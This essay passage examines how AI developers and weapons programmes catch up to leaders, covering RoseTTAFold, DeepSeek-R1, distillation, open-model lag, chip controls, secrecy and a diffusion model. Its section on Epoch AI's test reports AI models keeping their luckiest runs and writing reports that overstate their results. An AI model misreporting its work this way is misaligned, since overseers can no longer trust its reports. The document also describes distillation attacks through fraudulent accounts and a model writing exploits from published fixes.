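Biologists had tried for decades to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its components. On 30 November 2020 the organisers of CASP, a contest held every two years, announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had scored a median of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. DeepMind outlined the system in a talk at the contest's conference but did not publish the full method and code until 15 July 2021.

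David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had come second. On 15 June 2021, six and a half months after the announcement, it posted a paper on its own new system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2.

*Accurate Prediction of Protein Structures and Interactions Using a Three-Track Neural Network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five features of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind had disclosed. For example, the network refined the positions of atoms directly, and DeepMind had trained the whole system in one piece, from sequence to finished structure. Baek and colleagues tried different combinations of the five. Including or omitting each feature gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and each feature could also take many forms. Their best version went beyond what DeepMind had described by passing information back and forth between the sequence, the distances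 between amino acids and the three-dimensional structure.

So the laboratory had a good deal of route knowledge. It also had years of experience and the best system outside DeepMind, which it would have kept improving anyway. A laboratory without that experience or a comparable system could have waited one more month and downloaded DeepMind's code.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In the announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. It also reported that o1's scores improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not describe the specific procedure, and it hid the full reasoning from users, giving competitive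 advantage as one of its reasons.

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. It released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1's preview. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the finished version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

DeepSeek's method, which it described in the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), was simpler than many outsiders had expected. The researchers took a model that the company had already built, DeepSeek-V3, and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model made several attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded the correct ones. An attempt with reward r then received the score

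(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose one attempt in four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes reasoning like the correct attempt's more likely. Trained this way without worked examples, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same competition.

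DeepSeek had published that scoring rule in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before o1. It was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics, so the news of o1 can't have made it start much sooner. The announcement may have shortened the search by showing that long chains of reasoning were worth pursuing, but DeepSeek still tried two methods that didn't work well for it. One used a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, and the other was a tree search like those in game-playing programs. Outsiders had suspected that o1 relied on one or both.

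The last stage was quick because the expensive part, the V3 model, already existed. Daya Guo, one of the lead researchers, wrote on X that training the full-sized R1 models began only after DeepSeek released V3 in late December, and took two to three weeks. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of R1's training at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for V3. Neither figure covers salaries or the earlier experiments.

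OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He wrote this the same week OpenAI accused DeepSeek of misusing its models, so he had little reason to be generous.

The same news seems to have mattered more to another Chinese company, Moonshot, which released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. One of its researchers, Flood Sung, wrote afterwards that a co-founder had seen the value of long reasoning in small experiments more than a year earlier. Moonshot had not made it a priority because of the cost. By his account, o1 changed that, so the news mostly gave Moonshot a reason to commit to it.

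| Leader and follower | What the leader had disclosed | Lag | Follower's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, Gopher | Design, size and data, but not the weights or training software | 7 months to a trained model | DeepMind's existing staff and Google's data centres |
| GPT-3, OPT-175B | The same | 23 months to publication | 11 people and about $6 million of computing |
| AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold | Five features of the design | 6½ months to a paper, with lower accuracy | A university laboratory with the second-best system |
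| o1, DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning | 4 months | V3 (about $5.6 million of computing) and $294,000 more |

All four followers were already strong in the field. DeepSeek and DeepMind had also been doing similar work before the leader announced its success, so their lags of four and seven months do not show how long a newcomer would have taken.

### Papers, people and copied answers

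A follower in AI can get know-how from organisations other than the leader. Cottier calls one version of this a diffusion cascade. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3, so engineers at the chip maker Nvidia worked out how to train models of that size. They published their code and explanation, which made OpenAI's secret less valuable. Meta built on this code for OPT-175B, and several others also built on it.

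Once a follower publishes its method, later followers need much less time and money. Four days after R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that they had reproduced its main effect for under $30, in a small model that played a number game. The model did not rival o1, but the team did not have to search for a method because DeepSeek's paper had described one.

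Know-how also spreads when researchers change companies. Several of the researchers who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and by December they had published research on a language model with 52 billion parameters. Such moves explain less of DeepSeek's progress. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that more than half of the company's researchers had never left China to study or work.

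Unlike the bomb-builders, a follower in AI can also put questions to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek's paper reports that, for models with 32 billion parameters, distillation worked far better than reinforcement learning, the method that had made R1 strong. A model trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the mathematics competition, while one trained on about 800,000 examples that the researchers had produced mainly with R1 scored 72.6%.

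A small set of examples can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an existing open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the open model's score on the competition from 26.7% to 50%. The model must already have had most of the skill, since 1,000 examples could hardly have taught it that much mathematics.

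OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately used OpenAI's outputs, though some web pages in V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Users could not see o1's full reasoning, which limits how much anyone could have copied from it directly. But nobody outside DeepSeek can rule out that copied answers improved V3.

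More recently, *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would yield the material that developers try to hide. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and we can't infer from the number of exchanges how many months they saved.

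### Testing AI models as followers

When the follower is an AI model, researchers can cut off most of these channels by denying it internet access and choosing a result published after its training data ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The target was a method called SDPO, which improves a language model by having it teach itself from its own mistakes.

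Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and Epoch lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs and kept the luckiest results, then wrote reports that made their methods look better and more original than they were.

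By the time Epoch was writing up the results, two newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both showed signs of remembering it. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt SDPO and got the highest score of any model in the test. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but dropped the approach after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results.

The difference between the older and newer models may reflect more than the value of know-what. The newer models are better at research, so they might have scored higher even without having seen the paper. They also remembered details of the method, so they had know-how as well as know-what. Epoch could not use a newer model that had never encountered SDPO as a control, because nobody can easily remove one paper from a model's memory.

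Epoch also ran the opposite control by giving Fable 5 the text, so the same model attempted the task with and without the paper. Even with it, Fable 5 fell short of the published result. This is better evidence than the newer models' results that a method can remain difficult to build after someone has explained it, though it comes from one model and one task.

Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO after early failures, even though it had apparently learned that the method had worked elsewhere. Knowing this should help a follower persist, so either the model did not rely on what it had learned or it could not find its mistake.

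Epoch's test was not designed to isolate existence knowledge. A closer approximation is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, in which the AI company ran 18 models on a public challenge without internet access. The models had to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and knew that a better one existed but not what it was. The human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in its best run, which took almost nine days, so it closed

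(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82%

of the gap. Sol closed 36%, and the weakest model that improved on the recipe closed 7%.

Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The better models experimented more carefully, measuring how much results varied by chance, repeating borderline tests, and returning to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Weaker models dismissed whole families of ideas after one bad run. Grok 4.5 twice threw out a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. All the models had the same hint, so the hint can't explain the spread from 7% to 82%, much of which seems to come from differences in know-how.

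Fable 5 did best in this test and worst in Epoch's, but the tasks were very different. In this one, a model could shorten the training recipe through many small adjustments already in the literature, while Epoch's models had to match the gain from one recent idea they had not seen. Prime Intellect also reported each model's best run, usually out of three or more. Neither test included models that had no reason to think improvement was possible, so neither can show how much that belief contributed.

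Knowing the route can be enough when little work remains. A security fix for a web browser shows where the old version was vulnerable, but an attacker still has to write a program that exploits the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A fix points to a few lines of code, and the model can check immediately whether its attack works. Someone trying to reproduce SDPO has to wait for a training run and then decide whether a poor result comes from the method or a bug.

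### How far behind are the followers now?

The best-measured followers are developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading models are closed, and their developers withhold both the weights and the methods. To measure the lag, researchers usually take an open model's score on some test, find the first closed model that did as well, and compare the two release dates.

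Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. On Epoch AI's general index, open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, up slightly from its October 2025 estimate of three months.

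The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, Uren (2026) argued that open models had closed the gap and that nobody could now keep dangerous hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. Epoch's later figure suggests that the gap had not yet closed, though a delay of half a year may be little comfort to network defenders.

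Developers can prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Some open models may therefore have caught up more on public tests than in general ability. Training on a leading model's answers could have the same effect if the follower asks it mostly about the kinds of problems in public tests.

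A single release can also change the estimated gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month later, and the analysis of 17 tests found the smallest gap at around that time. DeepSeek had applied one powerful new method to a model it already had, rather than gaining half a year of general skill in a month.

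These lags start when a company releases a model, which may be months after the model first works. OpenAI apparently held GPT-3 for seven months before publishing, and DeepMind held Gopher for a year. If the leaders still wait that long, their followers are further behind than the release dates suggest. The figures also don't show how much time followers save by knowing what the closed models can do, because every open developer knows this and there are none without that knowledge to compare them with.

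### Chips

EleutherAI lacked the chips it needed to copy GPT-3, and more information would not have supplied them. Extra chips can also make up for a shortage of skill, so a follower with few chips has less room for mistakes. Cottier estimated that replicating GPT-3 on a computing budget of about $2 million would take talent and hardware that only three to seven leading laboratories had. With about $10 million, a team of roughly four people with modest experience could do it, because it could afford failed runs and inefficient training.

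DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet *Waves* in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the American ban on exporting advanced chips. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models, and attributes the gap to a smaller amount of training computation. The company knew that more computation would improve the model and had the skill to use it.

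Chinese companies have partly avoided the export controls by renting chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Data centres need a licence to use advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*Business Times*, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to rented chips abroad. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Moonshot would have reason to exaggerate the harm if it hoped to change the rule.

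A longer interval between releases would increase the follower's average lag even if each new model were as close to the leader as before. Suppose the leaders advance steadily and a company is three months behind on the day it releases a model. If it releases a model every six months, it is nine months behind just before the next release and six months behind on average. If it releases one a year, the average rises to nine months. In practice, each model would probably also be weaker, because the company would have fewer chips to train it on.

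American companies are trying to stop distillation while the government restricts access to chips. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the lag alone won't show which restriction was responsible. Better evidence would come from companies affected by only one of the restrictions, such as a Chinese developer with enough chips at home but no access to American models.

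## What can a leader protect by secrecy, and for how long?

A leader can slow its followers by restricting what they can buy, as export controls on chips do, or by restricting what they can learn. It can hide that it has succeeded, which approach it used, or how to carry out that approach. Each kind of secrecy lengthens a different part of the follower's work and has a different drawback.

| What the leader hides | What the follower lacks | What the leader gives up |
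|---|---|---|
| The result | A reason to start, or to carry on after failures | Selling the result, using it openly or deterring anyone with it |
| The approach | A shorter search | Credit, and outside criticism that might expose mistakes |
| The know-how | A shorter building stage | Easy cooperation with partners, and staff who dislike working in secret |

### Showing a weapon or hiding it

In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, Brodie wrote in the early 1950s that the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave away the most important single secret about the atomic bomb, which was that it existed. But the Americans could have kept that secret only by not using the bomb, and a weapon that nobody has heard of can't deter anyone. Brodie had little doubt that the Soviet government wanted other countries to detect its first atomic test in 1949.

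Brodie thought that whether to reveal a weapon depended on how easily an enemy could copy or counter it. Chlorine gas worked best in the First World War on the day the Germans first used it, because the defence was simple. He thought a government should almost never reveal such a weapon. An atomic bomb loses much less of its value when revealed, because a rival still has to build the plants to make one. Brodie described a "great hiatus" between revealing that a weapon exists and revealing how to make it. Once an enemy knew of a complicated weapon, he thought, it would learn little more of value without blueprints, detailed photographs, accounts of research problems and their solutions, or the weapon itself.

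That seems to underestimate how much a follower gains by learning which approach works, if a foreigner's hint was really enough to show the French which of their own hydrogen bomb proposals was right.

Some secrets last a long time. Japan began work on an oxygen-driven torpedo in 1922, and the Americans did not find out about it until well into the Pacific war. Brodie criticised the physicists who said the bomb had no secret worth keeping, arguing that a few years' delay could matter a great deal politically.

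Brodie's wartime examples show the drawbacks of secrecy. For almost two years, the Americans fired shells with a fuze that exploded them near their target only from ships at aircraft, so that no enemy could recover one on land. Their ground artillery did not use the fuze until December 1944. Brodie thought this was probably justified, since German gunners could have used the fuze against American bombers. He was more critical of the rules that barred American officers from mentioning radar long after the enemy was using it. British secrecy about Asdic, a device for detecting submarines, did more harm. It prevented any general discussion of the device's limits, and the navy relied on it too much and built too few escort ships.

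Governments had not always been so secretive. For most of the nineteenth century, engineering journals printed cross-sections of the latest naval guns, and the German arms maker Krupp invited foreign experts to its tests. Followers took advantage of this. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, left submarine experiments to richer countries. Six other navies had about 200 submarines between them when Germany had none. In 1905 he approved the purchase of one, and Germany's first boat was as good as any of its day. He could catch up cheaply partly because Krupp had already built submarines for Russia, so the know-how was available in Germany.

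### Ideas, data and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a more general classification. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. Several of his types concern what a follower could learn:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb.
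- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out an idea or data that anyone could already have found.
- A *template hazard* comes from an example that others can imitate, such as the way a successful firm organises its work.

Data in this sense are mostly know-how. Bostrom discusses existence knowledge under idea hazards, and notes that merely demonstrating a bomb can make it more likely that someone else will build one. His category of attention hazards explains why publishing something a second time can still help a follower. Someone looking for a way to do harm has many options, and a public debate about the most dangerous ones shortens the search.

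An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable, as Flerov did in 1942 after American physicists stopped publishing on fission. A leader that wants to hide a result therefore has to keep its silence from looking unusual, which is difficult for a company whose researchers normally publish.

### How long would a lead have to last?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superhuman AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. People who favour racing usually describe a weaker advantage, such as the "robust military superiority" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of.

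Bostrom compared past races for strategic technologies and found leads of months to years. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb and roughly five to match American missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads. The United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union did. He argued that whether such leads would be decisive in AI depended on how fast AI went from about human level to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would probably finish before its nearest rival began. If it took decades, several projects would advance together. If it took months, either could happen.

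A lead of the same number of months gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the view that trade and theft will always keep rivals close enough to balance the leader, and the effect of faster progress is one reason to doubt that view.

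The American nuclear monopoly suggests that a long lead may not be decisive. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities as soon as it had the weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The Americans never tried, so nobody can settle the argument. But although they knew how to make bombs, they had very few at first and may not have had enough.

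### Does an AI lead leak away?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that knowledge about AI is "leaky", so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. They note that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. They consider OpenAI's o1 model the most significant case. In their view, the release itself showed that the model's approach worked at scale, and competitors redirected their efforts towards it.

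Google chose to publish the transformer, so that case doesn't show how little a leader can keep secret. The o1 case is more relevant, but DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning when OpenAI announced the model. Distillation is better evidence of leakage, since leading companies have tried to prevent it and have not succeeded.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest patterns on chips. They attribute these leads to industrial capacity, huge investment and tacit manufacturing knowledge, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, the hiring of researchers and access to the models.

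People who think an AI lead can last usually emphasise the industrial part. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in leading models and argues that democracies, which have much more of it, should mainly avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic sells such models, so it would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is less confident. He thinks, as he writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, that China can compete unless American laboratories drastically improve their security.

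Arbel and Tokson also think a lasting lead comes from chips, data centres and electricity. The two sides therefore agree to a surprising extent about what a leader can protect, but disagree about how much of the American lead depends on it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* adds that a country could match the leader's models and still lack the data centres to run them widely.

Theft could undo much of this. A model's weights are a finished product in a file, so someone who steals them can run the model without knowing how to train it. Unlike the Soviet engineers who copied the B-29, a thief can make a perfect copy in the time it takes to transfer the file. The weights reveal much less about how to train the next model, so the leader could regain its lead if it stopped further thefts.

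For this reason, going faster might not increase the leader's advantage. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* judges that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after they built one. It suggests that the United States could have a larger lead when it reaches that level if it slowed down while rapidly improving security. This would work only if security improved faster than Chinese developers advanced through their own research.

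### A leader may not know that it is leading

Both sides of this dispute assume that the leader can tell roughly how advanced its rivals are. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (May 2025), Eric Drexler argued that governments can't be sure of their rivals' progress. A rival may have made discoveries in secret or stolen them, and the victim may not know which of its own secrets are safe. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it in 2023. Secrecy within a government makes the comparison harder, because its analysts can't see everything their own side knows.

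A leader would therefore find it hard to know how long a secret had lasted until after it was lost. The United States learned how much Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow only after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb. Drexler's argument is strongest for models that a company or government uses only internally, which may matter most in a military contest. It applies less to released products, because outsiders can test and compare them within days.

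Drexler concludes that no government can be confident of winning an AI race. He also thinks that gaining such confidence could be dangerous, because a nuclear power that expected to lose might take extreme measures to avoid losing. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that a decisive lead might help if countries could not otherwise cooperate to prevent a catastrophe, because one actor might then be strong enough to stabilise the world. But that actor would have to gain its lead without provoking the reaction Drexler fears, and its rivals would have no reason to trust it.

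A lead could also improve safety. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a model of technology races in which a project that is well ahead can put more effort into safety. By that reasoning, spies make a race more dangerous by reducing the lead. But the uncertainty Drexler describes weakens this benefit, because a project that can't rule out a hidden rival may hurry even when it is far ahead.

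Drexler's alternative is *structured transparency*, a system of checks that would let rivals verify agreed facts about each other's weapons without learning how those weapons work. Each side would disclose some existence knowledge but keep its know-how secret. The hard part would be designing checks that don't also reveal the know-how.

### Telling the public about dangerous capabilities

Suppose a company finds that its unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks. Network operators need to know so that they can prepare, and voters and legislators so that they can decide what the company may do. OpenAI itself argues that effective governance requires "visibility into how frontier capabilities are evolving". But followers would also learn from an announcement that such a model is possible.

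The news might save very little time for a large AI developer that is training more capable models anyway. A criminal group or small government that had never considered using AI this way could learn much more, because the announcement would draw its attention to a promising method. The company can reduce that risk by describing the danger in general terms, but it can't control who hears the announcement.

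In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) thinks openness about safety measures and a project's goals is plausibly beneficial. But openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make the race closer, which would make it harder for the winner to use safety methods that cause delay. Bostrom is right to include capability only as a possibility, because announcing a capability can reveal very little about the method. The Future of Life Institute has published a similar argument, that complete openness and complete secrecy both seem very bad and that there are many ways to combine them.

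One compromise is to inform a few people fully. The AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors have the same access as a company's employees and estimate the risk of its work. A government could then act on a dangerous capability without revealing it to rivals. The public would have to trust the assessors, though, and each additional person with access could leak or sell what they knew.

The project also proposes that companies spend perhaps a quarter of their computing power on safety research and publish nearly all of that research. Publication would discourage them from passing off ordinary development as safety work, because competitors would benefit from it too. But a company might leave its best methods out of safety experiments to keep them secret, which would make the research less relevant to its real models. The project would let companies withhold some code, such as code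 that reveals a model's design.

A leader has more reason to delay news that contains most of the method. A published security fix can give an attacker with an AI model nearly everything they need to exploit the flaw, so a company that finds a flaw has good reason to tell the software's maker first and the public later. Announcing that a model is good at finding flaws helps attackers much less.

### An equation for the follower

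Economists have tried to put a number on the rate at which a lead leaks away. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that are considering a joint pause in AI development. The weaker country advances in two ways:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Gan calls the last term diffusion, meaning the transfer of knowledge from the leader. Each month it closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap. In the full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as its computing power and models improve, and diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

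Take the simplest case, in which the leader stands still, the follower does no research and δ = 0.1. If the gap starts at G₀, then after t months it is

G(t) = G₀ × e^(−0.1t)

The gap halves when t = ln 2 / 0.1 ≈ 6.9 months. A quarter of it remains after about 14 months, and an eighth after about 21. It never closes completely, because the follower learns more slowly as less remains to copy.

Now let the follower do some research. Suppose it is 10 points behind on some scale of capability and gains 0.25 points a month by itself. With δ = 0.1 it gains another point a month from the leader, so it advances by 1.25 points a month. If the leader has been moving at the same speed, the follower is 10 / 1.25 = 8 months behind. If the leader then stops, the follower catches up after

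ln(1 + 0.1 × 10 / 0.25) / 0.1 ≈ 16 months

This is twice the follower's original lag, because diffusion weakens as the gap closes and the follower has to finish through its own slow research. Research alone would have taken it 40 months.

The equation also quantifies the idea that racing ahead pulls rivals along. If the leader doubles its speed to 2.5 points a month and keeps it up, the gap eventually grows to 22.5 points. That is nine months of progress at the new speed, only one month more than the original lead of eight. However fast the leader goes, its lead can't settle above 1/δ, or 10 months. Halving δ at the original speed would eventually double the lead to 16 months. On these assumptions, better security helps the leader much more than speed does. Bostrom suggested the same mechanism in 2011, writing that secrets might leak faster as the gap widened. The 10-month ceiling depends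 on leakage being proportional to the gap, and neither Bostrom nor Gan offers evidence that it is.

Secrecy also doesn't stop the follower's supply of chips from growing. In Gan's main example, both countries stop developing AI but keep adding computing power. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would catch up in 12 months, but one that waited two years to cheat would need only 5.7 months, even though the gap in capability had not changed.

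### Where does δ come from?

Gan inferred δ from two estimates by the AI Futures Project, which put China 4 to 8 months behind and guessed that it would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Using a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, he got a δ of 0.106. Diffusion would then supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan describes this share as implied by the model and not directly measured.

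The result is sensitive to the estimated lag. In the simpler version of the model, with constant research and a catch-up time of 12 months, a four-month lag gives a δ of about 0.24, which means diffusion alone would halve the gap in three months. If the lag is eight months, δ falls to about 0.07 and halving the gap takes nine and a half months. The AI Futures Project also chose a catch-up time longer than the lag partly because it believed that much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The high share of diffusion in Gan's model therefore reflects that belief and is not independent evidence for it.

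Even a well-measured δ would combine four things that this question needs to separate: news that a method works, published papers that outline it, engineers who change jobs, and stolen code. News of a success usually reaches every follower at once and may change a decision that day, while skill accumulates over months or years. Gan's equation treats both as one steady flow. That flow depends on the actual gap, not on what the leader has revealed, so a hidden success leaks as fast as an announced one, and the equation can't be used to estimate what hiding a result would achieve.

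Gan estimates that halving overall diffusion (δ) would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. He does not model how either could be done or what it would cost.

Whether security could halve δ depends on where δ comes from. Suppose two followers both have δ = 0.1. The first gets 0.08 of that from distillation and theft and 0.02 from public news and papers, and the second gets the reverse. If the leader stopped all distillation and theft, diffusion would take almost three years to halve the first follower's gap, but less than nine months to halve the second's. Until then, the equation would give the same forecast for both.
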